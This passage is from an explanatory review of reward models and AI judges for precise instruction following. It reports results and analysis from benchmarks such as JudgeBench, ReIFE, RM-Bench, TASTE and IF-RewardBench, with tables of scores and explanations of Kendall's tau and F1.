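1. Train a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled.
2. Test it on the pairs that people had labelled and find its mistakes.
3. Search the pool for unlabelled pairs similar to those mistakes.
4. Have several language models label the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

This produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed the rest of the pool without further human work. The team kept some pairs because their original labels matched its reward models' predictions, and it used language models to relabel pairs whose labels differed from its best reward model's predictions.

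Experiments on the first cycle suggest that the guidelines mattered. The starting model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. Adding pairs that people labelled without guidance raised the average to 71.4. Using the written notes raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2. Labels from language models alone added just 0.1. In another experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement.

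So written criteria contributed to the model's success, although the model never takes them as a separate input. Annotators applied a guideline to each pair, and the reward model learned from their choices.

But the data cannot be the whole explanation. Skywork trained six other models on the same 26 million pairs, and they scored between 40.0% and 49.1% on precise instructions. The best of them, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 17 points below the leader, which is the same size. A general advantage of Llama models does not explain the gap either, since Malik and colleagues got 44.4% from both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct when they trained the two on the same data. Skywork does not explain why one starting model gained so much more than the others. A developer who used Skywork's data with a different starting model might well score below 50%.

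Leaked test data is less likely to have inflated the V2 models' scores on RewardBench 2 than on other benchmarks, where Zhilin Wang raised that concern. RewardBench 2 appeared only about a month before the V2 models, and most of its prompts had never been public before then. Skywork also removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. It later searched for shorter matches in the responses as well and found no real overlap.

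### What the result means for models that take written criteria

LMUnit (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) scores a response against a "unit test", a question such as "Does the response directly address the prompt's query or topic?" Its training data combines human ratings, preference pairs and synthetic examples. Many of the synthetic examples pair a specific test with responses that satisfy it to different degrees.

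The model assigns a probability to each whole-number score k from 0 to 6, and the final score is the average:

score = Σ k · P(k)

If the model gives scores of 4 and 5 a probability of 50% each, the response scores 4.5. This avoids many of the ties that ordinary judges produce. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a single whole-number score instead, accuracy on the original RewardBench fell from 91.6% to 70.2%.

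On InfoBench, a set of instruction-following tasks, a 70B version of LMUnit agreed with the experts' consensus on 89% of yes-or-no judgments. This suggests that the model can apply a specific criterion well when given one, but the figure is not comparable with a best-of-4 score.

Finding the right criterion is harder. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues wrote separate tests for each prompt in the original RewardBench, accuracy was lower than with eight general tests, especially on the harder examples. The general tests cover qualities such as accuracy, clarity and thoroughness. One checks whether a response is "aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", which is a poor guide when the task is to follow an instruction exactly. With a test like that, LMUnit has to find the constraint in the prompt on its own, just as a scalar reward model does. Supplying the constraint as the test,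 for example "Does every sentence end with an emoji?", would better measure LMUnit's ability to score a response against a stated test.

Databricks introduced PGRM in August 2025 as a "promptable reward model", meaning that a developer can tell it what to look for. But in Precise Instruction Following, the only criterion that matters is in the user's prompt, which every scorer can read, so a developer's instructions can add little except emphasis.

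The Skywork model's win therefore shows that a scalar reward model can learn to check constraints in the prompt better than two models with an extra input for criteria, but not that it could apply a rule that appears only in a developer's policy. On about a third of the prompts, even the best of these scorers preferred a response that broke the constraint stated in the prompt.

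## 2024 to 2026: larger models and judges that reason before a verdict

The reward model that scores highest on following precise instructions outputs only a number. AI judges and generative reward models can write out their reasoning before they decide, and since late 2024 developers have trained many of them to do so at length. These models are often newer or larger than the ones they replace, so a higher benchmark score alone doesn't show that the reasoning helped.

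### JudgeBench: telling right answers from wrong ones

JudgeBench measures whether judges can identify correct answers, not whether they follow a stated criterion. Each of its 350 pairs has one correct and one incorrect answer to a hard exam question, logic puzzle, maths problem or programming task. Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions for which it gave both correct and incorrect answers. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, their style reveals little about which is correct.

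In the first row below, GPT-4o was prompted only for a verdict. The other judges had to write their own answer first and then analyse both responses.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
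| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.8% | 54.1% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 56.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as failures, so a judge that guessed at random in each order would score only 25%. Their description of GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing is therefore a little harsh. The score doesn't distinguish GPT-4o's consistent mistakes from its contradictions.

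GPT-4o was also judging its own mistakes, which could have made the test unusually hard for it. To check, the researchers built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, no better than on its own, so judging its own answers probably isn't the main reason for its low score.

GPT-4o's score rose by less than 6 points when it wrote an analysis before its verdict, which is within the margin of error. The models that OpenAI and DeepSeek had trained to reason at length did far better with the same prompt. Those models also differ from GPT-4o in other ways, so the best evidence for the effect of reasoning comes from o3-mini. Tan and colleagues ran it at three levels of effort, and it scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% as the effort increased.

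o3-mini got 36 more pairs right at high reasoning effort than at low. The gain was 20 pairs on the 98 logic puzzles but only 7 on the 154 knowledge questions, probably because reasoning for longer helps a model solve a puzzle but doesn't help it recall a fact it never learned.

Scores also rose with model size. Llama 3.1 405B scored 16 points higher than the 8B version, but still well below o3-mini at low reasoning effort.

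Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two scores matched less closely within each subject. In coding, for example, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Still, a high JudgeBench score seems to depend largely on being able to solve the problems.

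Reasoning models had a smaller advantage on IFBench than on JudgeBench. In IFBench, the wrong response breaks a stated constraint, such as giving exactly three tips. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o by 7 points on IFBench and by 17 on JudgeBench. The lead for o3-mini was 9 points on IFBench and 14 to 24 on JudgeBench, depending on reasoning effort.

### ReIFE: 25 models and 15 procedures

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of model and procedure more cleanly by running each of 25 open models with each of 15 procedures, for 375 judges in total. It tested them on LLMBar's natural and adversarial pairs, 200 pairs from MT-Bench and 411 from InstruSum. InstruSum is a useful test of stated criteria because each prompt contains an article and a specific requirement for its summary. All accuracies are averages over the two response orders.

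The table shows how six Llama models did on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. In the direct procedure, the model reads some rules and gives a verdict without explanation. The last column shows each model's gain from whichever of the other 14 procedures worked best for it.

| Model | Direct verdict | Average of 15 procedures | Gain from best procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 36.6% | 11.8 points |
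| Llama 3 8B | 43.6% | 47.9% | 17.9 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.7% | 71.5% | 8.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 54.7% | 18.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 80.2% | 5.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.1% | 81.3% | 4.7 points |

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released a year after Llama 2 70B, was 47 points more accurate without writing any reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B also beat the 8B version by 28 points, while the further gain at 405B was within the margin of error. The gain between generations was smaller on InstruSum, where accuracy at 70B rose from 66.9% to 79.4%.

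No procedure came close to a gain of 47 points. The gains in the last column are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of 14 results afterwards favours those that were high by chance. Still, weaker models tended to gain more from a good procedure. The choice of procedure hardly affected how the models ranked. The direct verdict put them in almost exactly the same order as the average of all 15 procedures did, with a rank correlation of 0.983.

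The next table averages over all 25 models and compares eight of the procedures.

| What the judge writes before its verdict | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.7% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| An explanation | 73.6% | 53.6% | 64.9% |
| Nine explanations, followed by a vote | 74.9% | 54.1% | 65.4% |
| Its own evaluation criteria | 75.8% | 56.2% | 65.7% |
| Its own criteria and its own answer | 76.6% | 58.3% | 65.6% |
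| A separate analysis of each response | 76.4% | 61.8% | 63.8% |
| A comparison on each of several aspects | 77.1% | 42.3% | 62.3% |
| A two-round debate between assigned roles | 68.4% | 53.4% | 61.7% |

Asking the judge for an explanation made almost no difference on the adversarial pairs and slightly lowered accuracy on InstruSum. This agrees with the 2023 tests, in which brief reasoning didn't help GPT-4. Having the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them made more difference on the adversarial pairs, raising accuracy by 8 points, but it lowered accuracy by 2 points on InstruSum. The gain may come from the judge finishing both analyses before a polished response can make the other look worse.

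The comparison by aspects had the best average of all 15 procedures on the natural pairs and one of the worst on the adversarial pairs. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a list of aspects may count clarity, detail and tone separately, so that together they outweigh following the instruction. A developer who tests procedures only on ordinary pairs could easily choose one that makes the judge worse at enforcing a criterion.

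Training a judge on suitable examples had a larger effect than any procedure. OffsetBias-LM, a version of Llama 3 8B trained as a judge, scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs, 36 points above the original model. Training a model as a judge can also lower its score. Prometheus 2 scored 37.3%, while Mixtral 8x7B, the model it was built on, scored 58.9%.

All of these models except o1-mini predate training for long reasoning, so ReIFE provides little evidence about what such training adds. That model reasons internally even when the prompt asks only for a verdict. It scored highest on the adversarial pairs, with 88.6% against 84.5% for GPT-4o, but the gap is within the margin of error. Both models scored 81.3% on InstruSum.

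### Training a reward model to reason

In 2025, several groups used reinforcement learning to train generative reward models to reason. The basic method uses pairs of responses with a label marking the better one. The model reads a pair, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict, and it receives a reward when the verdict matches the label. Over many pairs, it becomes more likely to write reasoning that leads to a correct verdict. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. If the labels reflect general preference, the model learns to predict general preference, and the method doesn't train it to put a stated criterion first.

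J1 uses this kind of reward for both questions with checkable answers and open-ended requests. Whitehouse and colleagues designed the rewards to encourage thinking and reduce judgment bias. They found that the trained models outline evaluation criteria, write a reference answer to compare with the responses, and re-check whether the responses are correct. Zeng and colleagues had prompted judges to outline criteria and write reference answers in 2023, and both steps also helped the average judge in ReIFE.

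*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model that is also trained with reinforcement learning and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It is prompted to consider instruction fidelity, helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail, and not to favour a response for its length or position. It takes exactly two responses at a time, to leave room for the reasoning. Comparing every pair among the four responses to a RewardBench 2 prompt would therefore take six judgments, or twelve if each pair is judged in both orders, whereas a scalar reward model needs four quick scores.

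*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which can score one response or several together. The model writes its own principles for judging the request, critiques the responses against them and then assigns scores. Its training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, uses reinforcement learning to improve the principles and critiques. Developers can run the model several times in parallel, with different principles each time, and combine the scores by voting. A separate "meta reward model" can improve on a simple vote. In the paper's experiments, sampling more judgments could help more than training a larger model.

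DeepSeek-GRM and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B were both built on Gemma 2 27B, but the Skywork model scores responses without writing any reasoning, so the two allow an unusually close comparison on stated constraints. On the IFEval part of PPE, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% with a single judgment and the Skywork model scored 54%. The gap is clearly significant if every pair is treated as independent, but borderline if only the 512 prompts are. The two models also had different training data, so reasoning may not explain all of the gap. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a scalar model about a quarter of their size, scored 64%.

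### RM-R1: less influence from style

RM-R1 is trained first to imitate reasoning from stronger models and then with reinforcement learning. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric and judges the responses against it, while for a maths or coding problem, it works out the correct answer before judging. Some versions start from an ordinary Qwen model and others from a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ("distilled" below). *RM-R1* (2025) reports their scores on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in a hard pair has the more elaborate style.

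| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Maths | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 70.1% |
| RM-R1 7B, ordinary Qwen | 79.2% | 71.7% | 59.7% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 70.2% |
| RM-R1 7B, distilled | 75.9% | 73.1% | 68.1% | 64.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% | 72.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 78.0% | 69.2% | 54.9% | 69.5% | 54.7% | 53.2% | 67.3% |
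| RM-R1 32B, ordinary Qwen | 86.3% | 80.5% | 70.4% | 75.3% | 80.2% | 66.8% | 79.1% |
| RM-R1 32B, distilled | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 83.9% |

The 7B RM-R1 model that started from ordinary Qwen had the same average as the 8B Skywork model, but it scored 13 points higher on hard pairs and 10 points lower on easy ones. By the calculation used earlier for RM-Bench, the Skywork model detected about 49% of the errors when styles matched, and style overrode more than a quarter of those detections. The RM-R1 model detected slightly fewer errors, about 43%, but style overrode only a tenth of its detections. So at this size, RM-R1 did better on hard pairs because style misled it less often.

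The 32B RM-R1 model scored higher than the 27B Skywork model in every column. The two models have different base models and training data, which may explain some of the lead. A scalar model can also learn to resist the influence of style, as the Skywork-Reward-V2 models seem to have done.

The RM-R1 models that started from a distilled model, and so had a stronger background in reasoning, did better in maths but slightly worse in chat than the other RM-R1 models. They scored 17 points higher in maths and 3 lower in chat at 7B, and 15 higher in maths and 4 lower in chat at 14B. At 32B, they gained 12 points in maths and 7 in code but lost 1 in chat. RM-Bench's chat pairs test for factual errors, not broken constraints, but they are closer to ordinary requests than maths problems are.

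On the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best scalar model are too close to rank. Reasoning can clearly make a judge good at checking constraints, but a small scalar model with the right training can do about as well.

### TASTE: reasoning without a checkable answer

Unlike a word limit, the quality of a research proposal gives a reasoning judge nothing definite to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI judges prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

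Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the other 18 models clearly differed from chance. Even Fable 5's result could be due to chance, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. Its 69% on the 74 pairs that combined proposals from different prompts is harder to attribute to chance.

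Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The labels also have limits. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate each batch of 15 proposals, followed by an hour of discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five models in two formats, comparing two proposals in one prompt and scoring a single proposal. Only Fable 5 improved in both formats with more reasoning, from 48% to 60% when comparing and from 46% to 58% when scoring. Each gain is about 11 pairs, too few to rule out chance from the percentages alone. Both formats used the same pairs, so the two gains aren't fully independent evidence.

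One failure in TASTE does involve a written criterion. Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in response to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The rubric included an instruction to raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models had this rubric in their prompts, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of their justifications suggested that the question had driven the prediction, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

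Fable 5's overall scores imply that it chose correctly on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few pairs. The error is the opposite of the one in LLMBar, where judges gave the user's instruction too little weight. A developer who wants a judge to ignore something may get better results by removing it from the prompt than by adding a rule against considering it.

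## 2026: ranking several responses against a checklist

A request often contains several constraints, and many responses meet only some of them. Most earlier benchmarks only test whether a scorer prefers the one response that complies, but some training methods compare a whole group of responses to the same prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a judge can rank up to eight responses by how well they follow the instruction.

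The test has two versions. In the first, the judge receives a checklist of the constraints and decides whether a response meets each one. The response's score is the share of constraints it meets. In the second version, the judge has to find the constraints itself.

### 842 instructions and 6,011 responses

The 842 instructions come from 14 public benchmarks, real use of a chat service and, in 100 cases, a language model. Of these, 393 are single requests and 202 are conversations in which constraints from earlier turns may still apply. The other 247 include a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Each instruction has 5.4 constraints on average. Language models drafted most of the checklists, and people corrected them.

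For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. Two people independently judged each response on every constraint, and a third resolved their disagreements. For about a quarter of the instructions, a program from the source benchmark did this checking.

Wen and colleagues recorded a preference between two responses only when one was at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. If each response met a constraint that the other broke, they recorded no preference, because the right order would depend on which constraint mattered more.

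Annotators then reviewed these preferences and kept 71% of them. They removed ambiguous pairs, including those in which the worse response was better written. LLMBar's adversarial pairs were chosen to be of this kind, so the two tests measure different things. In IF-RewardBench, surface quality should favour neither response on average, and the better response is the longer one in 49% of pairs.

### Kendall's tau with four responses

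Wen and colleagues give an example with four constraints. The user asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. Counting the words and letters in four responses gives this table:

| Response | Meaningful | 8 words or more | 10 letters or fewer | Lists the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I see three green trees in the street." (with list) | Yes | Yes | Yes (8) | Yes |
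| "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat." (with list) | Yes | Yes | No (13) | Yes |
| "She sees bees at the tree." | Yes | No (6) | Yes (7) | No |
| "The brown fox is runing." | Yes | No (5) | No (14) | No |

The trees sentence beats the other three, and the cat and bees sentences both beat the fox sentence. Neither the cat nor the bees sentence is preferred over the other, because the cat sentence meets more constraints but only the bees sentence keeps to the letter limit. Five of the six possible pairs therefore have a preference.

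Kendall's tau measures how well a judge's ranking matches these preferences. If C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order, then without ties:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. If a judge ranks the sentences trees, cat, fox, bees, it gets four of the five preferences right and one wrong, so τ is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, which is 80% here.

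Judges that use a checklist often give two responses the same score. IF-RewardBench uses a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, gives the general formula. If the judge has T tied pairs and the reference has none, it reduces to:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D)(C + D + T))

For example, a judge might miss that the cat sentence uses 13 letters and tie the cat and trees sentences with full marks. If it got the other four preferences right, it would score 4/√(4 × 5) = 0.89.

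### Judges pass responses that fail

Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge when given a checklist, scoring 0.609. People who had not worked on the labels scored 0.755, so even careful human judges don't fully match the final labels.

The table also shows F1 scores for constraints that responses met and for those they violated. The F1 score for violations combines recall, the share of real violations that the judge found, and precision, the share of reported violations that were real.

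F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge, with checklist | Tau-b | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated | Violations found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.845 | 0.335 | 25% |
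| Passing everything | – | 0.85 | 0 | 0% |

The last row and last column are calculated from the published figures. They are only rough, because they treat all the judgments as one pool in which 74.6% of constraints were met, while the benchmark averages F1 over instructions.

Every judge has a high F1 score for constraints met, but a judge that passed every response on every constraint would score about 0.85, the same as Llama-3.3-70B. The F1 score for violations separates the judges much better. Llama missed an estimated three-quarters of the violations, and about half of those it reported were false alarms. The corresponding estimates for Gemini 3 Pro are about 40% and a fifth.

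Missing a violation also makes the ranking less accurate, because two responses that differ only on that constraint get the same score. A judge that passes every response on every constraint can't rank them.

The differences at the top of the ranking are less certain than those between the judges in this table. If tau-b has a standard deviation of 0.5 across instructions, the 95% margin on an average score is about 0.035, and it cannot exceed about 0.07 whatever the standard deviation. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.572, so it may be as good as Gemini 3 Pro, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6 is too large to be due to chance.

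### A checklist helps most when the constraints are scattered

Without a checklist, a general language model compares every pair of responses, and Wen and colleagues use the results to rank the responses by Elo rating, the system used in chess. The table gives tau-b with a checklist, then without one.

| Judge | Single request | Conversation | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 | 0.572 / 0.513 |
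| GPT-5 mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 | 0.519 / 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 | 0.395 / 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 | 0.422 / 0.270 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.202 / 0.098 | 0.214 / 0.127 | 0.296 / −0.062 | 0.238 / 0.054 |

On average, every judge did better with a checklist. Wen and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble identifying the constraints in a complex instruction. But the checklist made no clear difference for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on single requests. These models can apparently find the constraints when one message contains them all. They benefit from a list when some constraints come from earlier in a conversation or from a system prompt.

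Besides the checklist, the two settings differ in how they present responses to the judge. With the checklist, the judge grades each response separately, and ties can lower its tau-b. Without it, the judge gets two responses side by side, which may make differences easier to detect. The checklist itself could therefore help more than the table suggests.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

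Most of the difficulty with system prompts comes from 50 instructions taken from IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often make conflicting demands. When they conflict, the response that follows the system prompt is labelled as better. In one case, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a holiday and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks.

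GLM-4.6 and GPT-5 mini both chose the other response. GLM-4.6's stated reason was that the user's request was more recent and more specific. Gemini 3 Flash got this case right, but in a similar case about a blog post it chose the response that followed the user's request.

On these 50 instructions, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474, which means each chose the labelled response in about a quarter of pairs. Of the 16 scorers tested, only Gemini 3 Flash (0.161) and GPT-5 mini (0.211) scored above zero.

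Excluding these instructions raises GLM-4.6's average score on system prompts from 0.189 to about 0.38, slightly above its score on single requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rises to about 0.38, close to its 0.397 on single requests. So these two models judge responses about as well with a system prompt as without one, unless it conflicts with what the user wants. The IHEval instructions all belong to the system-prompt group, so the lower scores on conversations have a different cause.

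The judges' prompt may have contributed to these errors. Judges were told to decide which assistant "follows the user's instructions better" and to prioritise instruction following, but not that the system prompt takes priority. The checklists did give it priority, since those in the published examples list only the system prompt's constraints. An extra sentence in the judges' prompt might have prevented many of these errors, but Wen and colleagues do not report trying one.

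### Reward models were close to chance

Reward models were tested only without a checklist, and all scored below 0.21 on each type of instruction. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, at 0.133. LMUnit scored 0.081, and the distilled 32B version of RM-R1 scored 0.052.

Surface quality should favour neither response, so under the simple model used for LLMBar, tau without ties equals the share of violations a scorer detects. By that estimate, the Skywork model detected the deciding violation in 13% of pairs, RM-R1 in 5% and Gemini 3 Flash in 51%.

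Conflicts between system prompts and users also lowered these averages. The Skywork model scored −0.489 on the IHEval instructions, but it scored only 0.153 even on single requests, where no such conflict can arise.

RM-R1 scored 76.7% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, but the reasoning it learned did not carry over well to IF-RewardBench. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size, scored 0.178 there. However, general models do not always score higher than reward models, since Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B scored about 0.05, below the 8B Skywork model.

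### Size, reasoning and voting

Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. With a checklist, Qwen-2.5's score rose from 0.094 at 7B to 0.181 at 72B, and Qwen-3's from 0.230 at 8B to 0.285 at 32B. Model generation mattered at least as much as size, since the 8B Qwen-3 model scored higher than the 72B Qwen-2.5 model.

Qwen-3 and GLM-4.6 can run with reasoning switched off, so comparing each model with and without it tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than comparing different models. Wen and colleagues also sampled several judgments from each model and took the majority verdict.

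| Setting | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, no checklist | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Reasoning on | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.298 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.296 | 0.165 | 0.484 | 0.302 |
| Majority of 7 | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.484 | 0.304 |
| Majority of 9 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.480 | 0.293 |

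With the checklist, GLM-4.6 scored a third lower when it could not reason. The other three drops are small enough to be noise. Without reasoning, GLM-4.6 scored only slightly higher with the checklist than without it. A checklist specifies what to check, but the judge still has to count the words or look through every paragraph, and GLM-4.6 seems to need reasoning for that.

A majority vote over five judgments raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.484, and further votes added nothing. Voting corrects mistakes that a judge makes only some of the time, but it doesn't help when the judge misses the same violation on every attempt. Five judgments also cost five times as much as one, and the resulting score was still lower than GPT-5 mini's with a single judgment (0.519).

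### Which constraints are hardest to judge

Judges did best on constraints about numbers and format, which have fairly clear standards. They were worst, and furthest behind people, on style (such as "magical realism") and situation (such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War). Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit such constraints, which a response can partly meet.

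In the 2023 tests, counting words and checking letters were among the hardest tasks for a judge. A judge that can write out its count has less trouble with them, which may explain why numerical constraints are now among the easier ones to judge.

Judges also had more trouble with instructions that set a series of tasks, each with its own constraints, and with conditional rules. One conditional instruction asks for a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise, so the judge has to work out which rule applies before it can check the language. Accuracy fell as the number of constraints grew, and in conversations of four or more turns.

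Responses from stronger models were also harder for the judge to rank. Wen and colleagues think this is because the responses are better and more alike. One response from a weak model may miss half of a checklist and the next may meet most of it, while a strong model's eight responses may differ only in one missed detail. This is a problem for developers who keep using the same judge as the model they are training improves.

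### Why older tests are closer to saturation

Wen and colleagues ran the same judges on older benchmarks and concluded that LLMBar and RewardBench 2 are approaching saturation, meaning the best models have little room left to improve on them. The table shows seven of the 15 scorers. The last column converts tau-b to pairwise accuracy, ignoring ties.

| Scorer, no checklist | LLMBar, adversarial | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | IFBench | IF-RewardBench, tau-b | IF-RewardBench, accuracy |
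|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 0.513 | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 71.3% | 75.7% | 0.456 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% | 0.288 | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8% | 51.3% | 61.7% | 0.270 | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 64.4% | 62.8% | 0.133 | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 38.1% | 62.4% | 0.054 | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 70.5% | 41.9% | 57.2% | 0.048 | 52% |

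The claim is convincing for LLMBar. Ten of the 15 scorers got between 81% and 89% of the adversarial pairs right, and the experts who checked a sample agreed on only 95% of it. With 319 pairs, two scores near 85% must differ by about 5.5 points for the difference to be significant, so the test can no longer rank most of these ten. Their scores on IF-RewardBench range from 0.054 to 0.513.

The claim of saturation is weaker for RewardBench 2, where GLM-4.6 picked the compliant response only about half the time. It is stronger when the scores are converted to pairwise accuracy, which Wen and colleagues use to compare the tests. Under the two assumptions used earlier for RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Flash's 79.4% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between 86% and 91%. The subset is therefore nearly saturated for the strongest judges, but it still separates the weaker ones.

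IF-RewardBench is harder partly because each instruction has more constraints. The Skywork model did worse on benchmarks with more constraints per prompt. On RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one added constraint, its score implies that it recognised the compliant response about half the time. On IFBench, which adds three to five constraints to each prompt, it detected about a quarter of the violations. On the single requests in IF-RewardBench, which average 5.5 constraints of more varied kinds, it detected about 15% of them. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the number of constraints may not explain all of the decline. The model may also have learned to recognise the kinds of checkable constraint that are common in public data.

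### Results from later in 2026

In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, without a checklist. It scored 0.411, well above Qwen-3-32B (0.129) and the much larger GLM-4.6 (0.270).

They then gave Qwen3.5-27B a written evaluation procedure and a library of resources, including guidance on breaking an instruction into checkable conditions. The model opens the resources it needs and records evidence on each criterion before deciding. This raised its score to 0.524, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash. It scored 0.619 on single requests and 0.540 on conversations, both higher than Gemini 3 Flash's scores. On system prompts it improved from 0.287 to 0.413 but stayed behind Gemini 3 Flash's 0.489.

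An experiment on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench suggests that how a model uses extra resources matters more than the resources themselves. Pasting the resources into the prompt lowered Qwen3.5-27B's average from 83.9% to 81.0%, while letting the model consult them step by step raised it to 86.2%. Chen and colleagues note that their method takes more computation than a scalar model, which makes it slower.

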